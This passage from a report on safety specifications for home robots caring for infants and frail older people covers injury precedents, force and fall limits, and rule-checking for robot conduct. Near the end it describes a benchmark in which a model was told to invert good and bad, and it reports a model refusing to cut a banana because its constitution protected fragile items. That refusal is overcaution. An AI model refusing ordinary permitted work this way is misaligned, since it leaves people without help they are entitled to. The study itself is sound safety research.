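Better design also had limited success. A voluntary standard led makers to replace suction cups, which could suddenly come loose, with an arm that clamps onto the side of the tub. But 23 of the 174 deaths involved seats certified to the 2004 version of that standard, and CPSC attributed only three of those 23 to the arm coming loose.

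The mandatory rule of 2010 was stricter. A seat now fails if it tilts by 12 degrees or more under a 17-pound force. CPSC also reduced the size of the probe that testers push through the leg openings. The old probe came from tests of other baby products and was not designed for wet, soapy babies, who can slide through a smaller gap. CPSC staff found no seat on the market that met the new rule.

A humanoid standing by the cot and facing the baby looks far more like a babysitter than a plastic ring does. A maker whose only protection against unsupervised use is a sentence in the manual should expect parents to ignore that sentence.

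### Inclined sleepers and the missing deaths

Fisher-Price sold the Rock 'n Play Sleeper, a cradle that held a baby on a slope, from September 2009 to April 2019. Unstrapped babies died in it after rolling from their backs onto their sides or stomachs. ISO/IEC note that babies can turn over from about three months, so a sleeper that seems to suit a newborn can become deadly once the baby can roll.

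CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023) reports just over 30 known deaths when the company recalled the product in April 2019. By January 2023 the total was about 100, although Fisher-Price could not confirm the circumstances, or even the product, in some of the reports. According to 5NEWS, most of the additional deaths had happened before the recall but were reported only afterwards. The public count at the time of the recall therefore included only about a third of the deaths that had already occurred.

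A robot maker's clean first-year record is weak evidence of safety, because some injuries will not have been reported to the company and nobody will have connected others with the robot.

The United States later prohibited the sale of inclined sleepers and introduced a federal safety rule for infant sleep products, but neither step removed the sleepers that families already owned. The CPSC's *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric* (2023) said that babies were still dying in them. At least eight had died in a Rock 'n Play after its recall, and four in a similar product from Kids2.

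### Baby walkers, banned or redesigned

A baby walker is a seat on wheels for a child who can't yet walk. *Baby Walkers*, a guide for parents from the American Academy of Pediatrics, puts its speed at more than three feet per second. Most walker injuries happen while an adult is watching but can't react in time. In a survey of 157 parents whose child had been hurt in a walker, 29% had put that child back in it (Newswise, 1997).

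Canada banned baby walkers in April 2004, and the ban covers garage sales. Health Canada's *Injury Data Analysis Leads to Baby Walker Ban* (2005) cites 1,935 injuries to babies aged 5 to 14 months, recorded at 16 hospitals over twelve years.

The United States kept walkers legal and changed their design. In 1997 a voluntary standard added a stair-fall test, which CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Walkers* (2009) describes. The tester seats an infant dummy in the walker on a hardwood platform, and a falling weight pulls the walker towards the edge at up to four feet per second. The walker passes if it stays on the platform. CPSC made a stricter version mandatory in 2010.

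*Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues, 2018) estimated the number of injuries from a national sample of emergency departments. The Hospitalist gives the estimates as 20,650 injuries in 1990, 3,201 in 2003 and about 2,000 in 2014. The yearly average fell by another 23% after the 2010 rule.

CPSC (2010) suggested that the stair-fall test might explain most of the earlier drop. But parents were also buying fewer walkers, with sales falling from a peak of just under 2 million a year in the early 1990s to about 600,000 in 2005. Sims and colleagues partly credit publicity about the danger and stationary activity centres, which entertain a baby but have no wheels.

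The types of injury help to separate these explanations. Falls down stairs made up more than 80% of walker injuries in 1990–1996 but 41% in 2010–2014. If the only change had been fewer walkers, that share should have stayed about the same. Applying these shares to the totals for 1990 and 2014 suggests that stair injuries declined by roughly 95% and all other injuries by roughly 70%. So the test probably prevented many injuries in addition to those avoided because fewer walkers were in use.

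It did nothing about other hazards. CPSC knew of eight deaths in walkers between 2004 and 2008, and only one seems to have involved stairs. Three babies rolled into a pool or spa, and another pulled a slow cooker over by its cord. A ban covers all of these hazards if people obey it. CTV News' *Baby walkers banned in Canada for decades are being recalled* reports that a company sold 38 walkers online to Canadians between April and June 2026.

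Robots probably need both tests and exclusions. A maker can write a test for a specific, well-understood hazard, such as a robot toppling when a baby pulls on it. Unsupervised babysitting can go wrong in too many ways to test for, which is a reason to exclude it altogether.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A baby in a walker can reach hazards such as a slow cooker, and a robot can create the same danger by carrying the slow cooker to the baby. A robot can also undo childproofing. Stair gates, cupboard locks and medicine caps work because a baby lacks an adult's height, strength and know-how, but a robot built for housework needs much of all three. If it carries laundry upstairs and leaves the gate open, the gate no longer protects the baby. *Risk and protective factors for falls on stairs in young children* found that the odds of a stair fall were particularly high in families that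 used a walker and left gates open. The researchers thought that having a gate might have made some of these parents feel safer.

Robot testers may repeat the mistake made with the bath-seat probe. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the relevant safety standards come from industry and assume healthy adults who have learned the risks of their workplace. One standard for driverless trucks uses two cylinders to represent a standing and a lying person, and neither represents a crawling baby.

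Hazards are also less stable in a robot, because software can change its behaviour overnight. Gradual changes in walker design took years to make the stair-fall test inaccurate. CPSC found in 2009 that the test assumed an eight-pound walker when newer models weighed 11 to 14 pounds, so the heaviest might never have reached the intended speed.

Updates can also remove a hazard faster than a recall. Parents with a Rock 'n Play had to hear about the recall and act on it, whereas a robot maker could withdraw a dangerous function from every connected robot the same evening. This needs care when the robot looks after a frail older person, who may depend on the function.

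Makers also have a good argument against this comparison, because a robot, unlike a bath seat, can notice misuse. It could check whether an adult answers, refuse to babysit, and ring the parent as soon as it is alone with the baby. Many of the caregivers in the bath-seat cases were probably within earshot, and an alarm after thirty seconds might have saved some of those babies.

This is a real benefit, and the specification should require it. But it helps least when the parent is furthest away, and in the infant case the parent is at a pharmacy 15 minutes from home. A parent who knows that the robot will ring may also feel freer to leave, a danger that Rauchschwalbe and colleagues suspected with bath seats. A maker who wants credit for detecting misuse should therefore measure how often the robot detects it and whether parents leave more often once they own the robot.

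The robot's records could also shorten delays like the one that hid so many Rock 'n Play deaths. If the maker had to share a log of every time the robot was alone with a baby, a regulator would see a pattern of misuse long before anyone was hurt.

### The hazard list for the two households

The tables below assume a robot with roughly today's abilities and no safeguards yet. They also assume that the infant household repeats its 90 minutes every weekday, which would be misuse because the robot is not permitted to look after the baby alone.

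Severity is the worst credible result, and "serious" means an injury that needs hospital treatment or does lasting damage. Likelihood refers to the event in the first column. "High" means an ordinary household should expect it within a year, "medium" means a minority of households would see it in that time, and "low" means it would be rare but foreseeable across thousands of homes. These ratings are judgements. ISO/IEC want likelihoods based on facts, not intuition, so a maker should replace the ratings with data from supervised trials.

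| Infant case | Severity | Likelihood | First design response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baby chokes and the robot doesn't recognise it or can't help (harm by omission) | Death | Low | Refuse to babysit. If no adult answers, call the parent at once, before anything goes wrong. |
| The robot leaves a coin, pill or button battery within reach | Death | High | Put small objects only in closed containers above the baby's reach, then check the floor. |
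| The robot adds a pillow or blanket to the cot | Death | Medium | Exclude the cot from all housework. |
| The robot leaves a stair gate open | Death | Medium | Keep the robot on one floor and forbid it to open gates. |
| The baby pulls up on the robot, which moves or topples | Death | High | Have the robot sit low and keep still before the baby can reach it. |
| The baby puts a finger into a moving joint | Serious | Medium | Cover the joints and leave no gap that fits an infant's finger. |
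| The robot stops in a doorway and keeps the parent or firefighters out | Death | Low | Make the robot easy for one adult to push aside, even without power. |
| The parent asks the robot to give medicine and it gives the wrong one | Death | Low | Prevent the robot from picking up medicine containers. |
| An intruder takes control remotely | Death | Low, but many homes at once | Fit a physical switch that cuts remote control, and force limits that no remote command can raise. |

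The list includes the cot because makers train robots to make beds. In Figure's trial in thirty homes, a bed counted as successfully made if its pillows were in place and its cover was drawn up. Soft bedding can suffocate a baby, so a robot that made a cot to the same standard would create a hazard. The robot also often failed to collect every toy, and it may be more likely to miss a coin, which is harder to see.

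| Elder case | Severity | Likelihood | First design response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person falls out of the robot's sight and it doesn't notice (harm by omission) | Death | Medium | Provide an alarm pendant that works without the robot. |
| The robot tidies away the walking frame | Serious | High | Allow the robot to move the frame only towards the person. |
| The robot leaves a basket, cable or wet patch where the person walks | Serious | High | Check the usual routes after every task. |
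| The person leans on the robot and it gives way | Serious | High | Keep the robot beyond arm's reach while the person is standing. |
| The robot brings the wrong tablets or a second dose | Death | Medium | Keep medicines in a locked, timed dispenser that the robot can't open. |
| The robot stops in the hall and blocks the way out | Death | Low | Choose routes and stopping places that leave room for the walking frame. |
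| The robot is charging, updating or broken while the daughter thinks it is watching | Death | High | Have a separate device alert the daughter when the robot goes offline. |
| An intruder uses the robot to spy, steal or imitate the daughter's voice | Serious | Low, but many homes at once | Fit the same physical switch, and keep a phone that doesn't depend on the robot. |

Some of these responses conflict. A robot that keeps still whenever the baby comes near may block a doorway. One that stays beyond arm's reach can't hand a standing person a glass of water, so it should put the glass on a table. The switch that shuts out an intruder also shuts out a remote operator who could talk to someone lying on the floor. The 84-year-old would still have the pendant then, so the daughter has good reason to keep paying for it after the robot arrives. The specification's writer has to decide which hazard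 takes priority in each case and record why.

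## Setting limits on force, falls and heat

"Keep still before the baby can reach it" is a sensible response to a hazard, but nobody can test it until someone sets limits on distance, speed and force. Designers usually take these limits from published safety standards. The standards contain fewer limits for a robot alone with a baby or a frail adult than a buyer might expect.

### Which standards apply to a home robot

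The main standard is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry people, for users of any age or capability. ISO acknowledges in its summary that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for impacts such as collisions.

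The replacement for the 2014 requirements, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft in June 2026, and ISO does not appear to have published it since. ISO's 2024 draft adds clauses on cybersecurity and removes those on robots that carry people. It also states that it contains no requirements for transporting people, so it would not help the maker of a robot that carries a baby to the cot. According to *Robotics*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, one reason for the revision was that the 2014 requirements did not fully reflect the limits of the parts robot makers can buy.

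The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is drafting a second standard, IEC 63682, through its committee for household appliances. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, describes its subject as the foreseeable hazards of indoor household robots "encountered by all persons". BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, which appears to be the original proposal, excluded robots covered by ISO 13482. It may therefore be unclear which standard applies to a robot that both folds towels and watches over an older person. ISO's draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them is within its scope, so a maker who advertises care should probably start with that draft.

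Neither standard is specific to humanoids. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is the one that deals directly with robots that must balance themselves. It covers machines that could become unstable without power, which includes most two-legged robots. But it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO explicitly excludes household robots. It was a committee draft in June 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025.

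### Does the revision set any limits?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 avoids the hardest problem. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argued that safety depends on both the robot and the person, because the robot changes what the person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. Lee says the standard acknowledges some of the resulting hazards, such as unpredictable behaviour, but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them. IEEE Spectrum's introduction makes the broader claim that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods for the complexities of people and robots working together.

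The broader version is hard to reconcile with the documents. ISO's 2024 draft has clauses on collisions, physical contact, speed control and force control, and most of its clauses on hazards end with a section on verification. A companion report from ISO (2020) describes tests for injury in collisions, contact force, surface temperature and stability, many with pass or fail criteria. It also describes a test of whether the robot identifies objects correctly.

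Lee's narrower claim is better supported. The companion report lets each manufacturer choose the tests and their parameters based on its own risk assessment, so two manufacturers could test to different limits. The draft's clauses on mental stress and on people's awareness of the robot come closest to Lee's subject, but a test of one collision can't show how a person with dementia will behave around the robot after three months. The complaint about enforcement is less fair to the committee, because ISO can't enforce any of its standards. IEEE Spectrum printed no reply from the committee.

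Lee also rejects the obvious remedy of restricting where and with whom the robot operates, arguing that a robot that is safe only with healthy adults in tidy rooms is not really a domestic robot. This is a good reason not to advertise such a robot as suitable for every home, but a weaker reason not to restrict its use, since a family with a baby may be happy with a robot that does less.

Another of Lee's questions, "Whose gait sets the baseline?", applies just as well to pain.

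### Where the contact limits come from

The best-known limits on robot contact come from factories. *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) specifies how hard an industrial robot may touch a worker who shares its space. The Robot Report notes that ISO incorporated these requirements into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025.

The pressure limits are based on experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, increasing the pressure until it became painful. The force limits came largely from a review of earlier research. ISO chose pain as the threshold because, in a healthy adult, a blunt push normally hurts well before it injures.

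ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes quasi-static contact from transient contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body against something, such as a hand against a table, and the force continues. In transient contact, the robot bumps into someone who can recoil, and the force lasts a fraction of a second. For most of the body, the transient limit is twice the quasi-static one. The standard gives no permissible transient limit for the face or skull.

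A force limit isn't much use to someone programming a robot arm, who needs a speed. The conversion takes three steps.

1. Treat the body part as a spring with stiffness *k*. Compressing it until the force reaches *F* takes energy equal to *F*²/2*k*.
2. Work out the energy that the collision can put into the spring. This is ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed at which robot and person approach each other. The reduced mass *μ* combines the mass of the robot part, *m*ᵣ, and that of the body part, *m*ₕ, as *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). It is always smaller than either mass, because some of the motion goes into pushing the lighter object away.
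3. Set the two energies equal and solve for the speed, which gives *v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

The values usually quoted for an adult chest are a transient limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and a mass of 40 kg. A designer should check these against the current ISO 10218 before using them. If the moving arm has an effective mass of 4 kg, the reduced mass *μ* is 160/44, or about 3.6 kg, and the maximum speed *v* is 280/√(3.6 × 25,000), or about 0.9 m/s. The collision energy at that speed is only about 1.6 joules.

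The 0.9 m/s limit applies to the speed at which the arm and the person approach each other, so if the person walks into the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm may move at only 0.4 m/s. A hard edge or a fingertip concentrates the force, so the separate pressure limit may require a lower speed.

### Trying the formula on a baby

A ten-month-old weighs about 9 kg. If a designer enters that body mass in the formula and keeps the adult values for everything else, the reduced mass falls to about 2.8 kg and the permitted speed *rises* to nearly 1.1 m/s. A baby's chest is also softer than an adult's, because much of the ribcage is still cartilage. If the designer also halves the adult stiffness value, the permitted speed rises to 1.5 m/s.

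This is absurd as safety advice. The mathematics is correct, because a light, soft body does recoil more easily and generate less force. But the only input that could lower the speed is *F*, the force a baby can safely take, and nobody has measured it because no ethics committee would let researchers press a probe into babies until they cried.

| Input | Healthy adult's chest | Ten-month-old | 84-year-old with osteoporosis |
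|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted force, *F* | 280 N, from healthy adults | No accepted value | No accepted value |
| Stiffness, *k* | 25 N/mm | No accepted value, probably lower | No accepted value, possibly higher |
| Mass of body part | 40 kg | Less than 9 kg, the weight of the whole baby | Somewhat below 40 kg in a small person |
| Effective mass of arm | 4 kg | 4 kg | 4 kg |

The formula also doesn't account for what happens after the bump. A baby who has just pulled up to stand will topple at a light touch and may hit their head on the floor. A baby lying on the floor can't recoil from something coming down on them, so the contact is quasi-static.

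For the 84-year-old, pain no longer gives much warning of injury. Osteoporosis lowers the force needed to break a bone, which brings it closer to the force that causes pain, by an unknown amount. Dementia may also stop a person from reporting pain.

A push may do more damage by making the person fall than through the contact itself. If someone weighs 60 kg, their weight acts 10 cm inside the edge of their feet, and they don't step to recover, a steady horizontal push at a height of 1.2 m tips them over once it exceeds 60 × 9.81 × 0.10/1.2, or about 49 N. The industrial limits allow roughly three times that force, 140 N, on a healthy worker's trapped chest, so a robot could meet the factory standard and still knock over the person it is looking after.

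### Data that might stand in

Car-safety research has the most useful figures for babies. The US crash rule for airbags, FMVSS 208, uses a score called the head injury criterion, which combines how sharply the head decelerates with how long this lasts. The limit is 390 for a dummy of a one-year-old and 700 for a dummy of an average man. These limits relate to the risk of serious injury in a crash, so a robot's limit would have to be far lower. Judging by the difference between them, a baby's head tolerates much less than an adult's. The existing dummies could also be used to test robots.

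Laboratories have loaded donated thigh bones the way a sideways fall would, and found that bones from older donors broke at roughly half the force that broke those from younger donors. This is not enough to justify halving the industrial force limits for robots left with older people, because the tests concern breaking a hip in a fall, not bruising a chest or cracking a rib, and because age is a poor guide to how brittle a particular person's bones are.

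Better data may come from an ISO project on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025, which is listed in DIN's *Collaborative Safety*. A separate draft report, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025), proposes force, pressure and energy limits for foreseeable contact with machines. These limits cover the body only up to the shoulders, so they leave out the head, which a crawling baby leads with. ISO referred that report back to the committee in early 2026.

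ISO's 2024 draft includes a footnote to some of the standards it draws on, advising designers to consider whether the figures suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". This is good advice, but designers must still find suitable figures themselves.

A specification can avoid the need for some of the missing data by requiring the robot to stay still while the baby is near. The baby can then bump into it only at crawling speed, as with a sofa. This works only if the robot doesn't fall over.

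### What happens when a robot falls

Suppose a robot 1.68 m tall and weighing 30 kg, roughly the size of 1X's NEO, topples stiffly about its feet. If it is modelled as a uniform rod, its centre of mass starts 0.84 m up and the fall releases 30 × 9.81 × 0.84, or about 247 joules. That is more than 150 times the energy of the permitted bump to an adult's chest.

When a robot topples, its head moves fastest. If the robot falls like a rod pivoting at its base, the top lands at √(3*gL*), where *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *L* is the height. This comes to about 7 m/s, faster than if the head had dropped from the same height. The head hits like a 10 kg object, for which the contact formula would allow about 0.6 m/s against an adult chest.

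A fall that starts from a five-degree lean takes little more than a second. A real robot would bend its knees or put out an arm, which may soften the landing, but a robot that has lost power may not be able to do either.

Makers can reduce the danger by making the robot lighter, softer or shorter, or by putting it on wheels.

When a robot falls, the energy it releases is proportional to its weight, so a lighter robot releases less. Its head still lands at the same speed, because the formula for that speed doesn't include mass.

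Padding reduces the force of a blow by spreading it over a longer distance. If all 247 joules went into one spot that gave way by 1 cm, the average force would be nearly 25,000 N. Padding 5 cm thick would bring that down to about 5,000 N, which is still far too much for a baby. Padding doesn't help once the robot has landed. If the robot's feet rest on the floor and a baby is under the other end, the baby bears about half the robot's weight, or 147 N. That force slightly exceeds the limit for a trapped adult chest, and it lasts until somebody lifts the robot off.

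Height matters more. If the same robot toppled from a crouch 0.8 m high, it would release about 118 joules and its head would land at just under 5 m/s. A robot sitting on the floor with its legs spread is better still, because it needs no power to stay upright.

A wheeled base gives the robot the same advantage while it works. Suppose a 40 kg wheeled robot has its wheels 25 cm out from its centre of mass. Someone pulling sideways at a height of 60 cm would need about 164 N to tip it, nearly twice the weight of a ten-month-old. At a height of 1 m, 98 N would tip it, and a stumbling adult who grabs the robot could easily exceed that. A legged robot may stay up under a harder pull by taking a step, but it might step on the baby. Wheels can run over small fingers, so they need skirts that reach almost to the floor. They also can't climb stairs, which is an advantage in a home with a baby.

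A wheeled robot seems clearly better for frail older people, because a legged robot close enough to put a glass on the side table could fall on the person in the chair.

In a home with an infant, the safety zone has to cover the distance the robot can fall. A standing robot that topples can hit a baby 1.7 m away. If the robot takes three seconds to sit down and the baby crawls towards it at 0.5 m/s, it has to start sitting when the baby is 3.2 m away. Many living rooms are not much longer than that, so a two-legged robot should do its housework in a room the baby can't get into.

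### Pinching, heat and lifting

A gap can pinch a finger if it is wide enough to let the finger in and then closes. One of the standards that ISO's draft draws on sets minimum gaps for machinery, intended to leave enough space for the body part. A baby's finger is much thinner than an adult's, so a gap too narrow for a factory worker's finger may admit a baby's. Toy-safety standards have a better test for hinges. If a gap admits a rod about 5 mm thick, it must also admit one about 12 mm thick, throughout the hinge's movement. ISO 13482 doesn't apply to toys, but a robot maker could still use this test. Fabric over the joints also helps, as long as a baby can't work a finger underneath or chew through it.

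Heat is easier to limit, because burns depend mainly on temperature and time. In its advice on water heaters, CPSC warns that most adults will suffer third-degree burns after two seconds in water at 66°C, six seconds at 60°C or five minutes at 49°C. Babies and older people have thinner skin and burn faster. Fresh tea is hotter than 66°C, and a robot that trips while carrying it can scald someone well outside its reach. An older person may not accept lukewarm tea, so a kettle that pours one cup at a time, next to their usual chair, might be better than having a robot carry a hot mug.

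The robot's surfaces need a lower temperature limit than the drinks it serves, because its motors and batteries warm up and someone who has fallen against it may lie there for an hour. ISO's burn threshold for adult skin is 43°C for contact lasting eight hours or more.

Lifting a person combines all these hazards. If the friction coefficient against the clothing is 0.5, a robot holding a 9 kg baby between two hands must squeeze with at least 88 N from each side to keep the baby from slipping, and more if the baby wriggles. A weaker grip may drop the baby, and nobody knows whether a stronger one would hurt. Supporting the baby from below avoids the squeeze but makes it easier for the baby to roll off, and a baby who falls from 1 m lands at 4.4 m/s.

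Lifting an adult makes it harder for a robot to balance. If a 30 kg robot holds a 60 kg person 30 cm in front of its own centre of mass, their combined centre of mass moves 20 cm forward, roughly to the robot's toes. The robot then has to lean back to stay upright, and a fault brings both of them down. Stopping mid-lift can also be dangerous. NEO's motors are strong enough for such a lift, which is a reason to limit them.

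### Sample limits

The clauses below show how a specification might set such limits. Several numbers are placeholders that a maker should replace with better data, and the right-hand column gives the reasoning so that a reviewer can challenge it. These clauses do not make the robot fit to be alone with a baby. They apply both when an adult is nearby and when a parent has left despite the rules.

| Clause | Test | Basis for the number |
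|---|---|---|
| A robot that needs power to balance is sitting and still before an infant comes within 1.7 m. | A crawling infant dummy enters at 0.5 m/s from every doorway, 100 times in varied light. No failures. | The standing height of the robot |
| The sitting robot does not tip when a child pulls on it. | With the power off, pull sideways with 120 N at every point up to 80 cm high. | The weight of a 12 kg toddler, to allow for growth |
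| No joint within a child's reach can trap a finger. | A 5 mm rod enters a gap only if a 12 mm rod also does, through the full range of movement. | Toy-safety practice |
| The robot can't lift more than 5 kg in a home with an infant aged six months or over. | Command heavier lifts by voice, app and remote control. The arms must not exceed 50 N upwards. | Well below a ten-month-old's weight, but enough for a small basket of laundry |
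| In the elder household, the robot stays upright without power. | Cut the power at 200 random moments during chores, including while it carries its heaviest load. | The danger of a fall near a seated person |
| The robot never pushes a standing person with more than 25 N. | Block each moving part with a force gauge at heights from 10 cm to 1.5 m. | Half the push that tips a 60 kg person in the example above |
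| Within 1 m of a person, no part of the robot moves faster than 0.2 m/s. | Film 500 approaches to a seated mannequin and measure the speed. | A peak of about 60 N on a healthy adult's chest with a 4 kg arm, under a quarter of the industrial limit |
| The robot carries no liquid hotter than 45°C. | Offer it mugs at 40, 50, 60 and 80°C, with and without lids. It may lift only the first. | Below CPSC's five-minute burn temperature, with a margin for thinner skin |
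| No surface that a person can touch exceeds 43°C. | Run the robot at full load for two hours in a room at 30°C. | The burn threshold for long contact |

For the force tests, ISO (2023) has published methods for measuring contact force and pressure. They are meant for professional robots, but ISO says they may also suit consumer robots.

The limits on force and speed belong in the robot's lowest control layer. If a learned system runs that layer, the maker can cap the current to the motors instead. The caps will make the robot less useful, and some owners who paid $20,000 for a robot that can't lift a full laundry basket will look for a way to turn them off. Changing the caps should therefore require a service visit, so that someone can ask who lives in the house.

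## Writing rules of conduct and duties to act

Limits on force, speed and heat rule out some movements, but they don't specify what a robot should do. A robot can keep within all of them while a baby cries beside it for ten minutes. Designers have three main ways of specifying the actions a robot should take.

A fixed prohibition, such as "Never pick up the baby," has no exceptions. A conditional rule applies in specified circumstances, such as "When the baby has cried for two minutes, call the parent, unless an adult is in the room." A written principle, such as "Comfort the baby without putting it at risk," leaves the details to an AI model. The principle is much harder to test than the prohibition, but it also covers situations that the other two rules don't mention, such as hiccups, nightmares and a lost toy.

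### How experts write conditional rules

The most developed method for writing conditional rules is SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of carers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and future users can turn vague principles into rules of the form "when X then Y unless Z". Its example is a robot that helps someone dress at home.

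The group first chooses the principles that matter for the task, such as privacy, preventing harm and autonomy (control over one's own life). For each principle, it then looks for a stand-in that the robot can detect or do. Software can't measure autonomy, but it can recognise a spoken yes or no, so assent stands in for autonomy. This step produces simple first rules, such as "When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them."

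Next, the group looks for harm the rule might do. Open curtains expose an undressed user to the street, so autonomy conflicts with privacy. The group decides which matters more in this case and writes an exception telling the robot to keep the curtains closed and explain why. The group then examines the new rule in the same way. Because a refusal might badly upset the user, Townsend and colleagues add that the robot opens the curtains if an undressed user is highly distressed. The group stops when further changes no longer seem to improve the rule.

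That last exception is debatable. The user may be deeply embarrassed afterwards, and a human carer would probably fetch a dressing gown first. But because the rule is in writing, a nurse or daughter can read it and object before the robot acts on it.

The word "unless" needs care. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't tell us whether she might join remotely from Rome. In the same way, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" removes the obligation to open them but doesn't forbid it. The rule needs an "in which case" after each exception, and the order of the exceptions matters. The curtain rule then becomes three statements that a computer can apply whenever the user asks:

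- If the user is dressed, open the curtains.
- If the user is undressed but not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain why.
- If the user is undressed and highly distressed, open them.

People don't always fit neatly into categories such as "dressed" and "undressed". Someone in a short nightshirt, for example, is somewhere in between. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. This describes the nightshirt better, but testers would still have to find out how dressed someone must be before the robot opens the curtains.

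### How software finds faults in the rules

People from different professions can easily write rules that conflict. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman et al., 2023) describes a tool that translates each rule into a model made of events and clock ticks. The tool searches for a sequence of events in which the robot can't obey two rules at once. If it finds one, it shows the sequence to the people who wrote the rules.

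It also finds redundant rules. If the robot must always call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm, a rule that it must call within five minutes at night adds nothing. The extra rule causes no problems until someone edits one of the two rules and forgets the other.

Some faults appear only when the software considers all the rules together. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate the whole set into logic and check whether any course of events could satisfy it. They also list things the robot must remain able to do and things it must never do. The software can then detect rules that are too strict for the robot to do its job, or too loose to prevent a known harm. In nine case studies, which included care robots, they found 62 faults in 233 rules. Their tool highlights the rules responsible, and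 *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes how the tool turns a logical proof into a readable diagnosis, which matters because a nurse who helps to write the rules may not be trained in logic.

### A rule about a fall

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) trace one rule for a robot from first draft to repair in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. The robot is a prototype with wheels and an arm, for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to choose its tasks.

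The first version of the rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes when a person is on the floor. But someone who has slipped without injury may not want an ambulance. To respect autonomy, the rule-writers add an exception that forbids the robot from calling during those four minutes if the person does not assent.

Another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the person falls at noon and refuses help, and the alarm sounds at 12:01. The smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, but the fall rule forbids one until 12:04. A human reader could easily miss this conflict because each rule looks sensible by itself, but the software finds it.

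Checking the rules together reveals a worse fault. Because an unconscious person can't assent, the exception stops the robot from calling an ambulance for them, even though they need one most.

To repair the rules, Calinescu and colleagues cut the ban on calling to one minute and apply it only if the person is responsive. The robot must therefore now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether it gets an answer.

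The shorter ban doesn't quite remove the conflict. If the smoke alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot hasn't called yet, it has 30 seconds left to call but must wait a minute. It is safer to let a smoke alarm override any refusal, as Calinescu and colleagues do when they describe how the robot would apply the rules.

The repaired rule also leaves a gap after the first minute, when it neither forbids a call nor requires one. In the elder case, a person with mild dementia and a broken hip may keep insisting that nothing is wrong. A version for that household could read:

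> If the person is on the floor and the smoke alarm is sounding, the robot calls emergency support at once. If the alarm is not sounding, the robot calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person responds and refuses. If the person refuses, the robot calls the daughter and asks the person again every five minutes.

The person can still turn down an ambulance but won't be left lying on the floor until five o'clock. The daughter should get her parent's agreement to this before the robot's first day.

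Similar software can check a robot's design against its rules before anyone builds the robot. In one example from Calinescu and colleagues, the robot may finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software finds a case in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for pasta, and it calls for help too late. But the check uses a model of the robot, so it can't show that the real camera will spot someone lying behind the sofa.

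### Constitutions for robots

Google DeepMind has tried using a robot constitution, a list of plain-language rules that developers put in front of each request to an AI model. The model then judges whether an instruction violates the rules.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write most of the constitutions in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Given a photograph of an ordinary room, a model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator drew it in. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. To improve a rule, a model described a situation where following it would go wrong, amended the rule, and repeated the process.

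They tested the results on their ASIMOV benchmark, which draws on scenes like these, on hospital injury reports and on ethical dilemmas. The score is the share of instructions on which the model agreed with people about what was undesirable. In a second test, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution, to see how much protection the written rules gave on their own.

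| Constitution | Normal model | Model with good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines based on the idea of a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 lines inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 lines generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues rank the constitutions by the average of the two scores, and the 128-line version comes first with 84.3%. With a normal model, it scored only about four points higher than having no constitution. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the test, because a model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The constitutions helped much more when the model's values were wrong. A rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" still works in that case because the model can apply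 it without a sense of good and bad.

With the best-ranked constitution, the normal model's answers still differed from people's on one instruction in eight. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old, and current models would probably do better.

Detailed constitutions have other drawbacks. The 128-line version runs to about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and few people would read it before leaving a parent with the robot. A model can also apply the rules too literally. In a live demonstration, one objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

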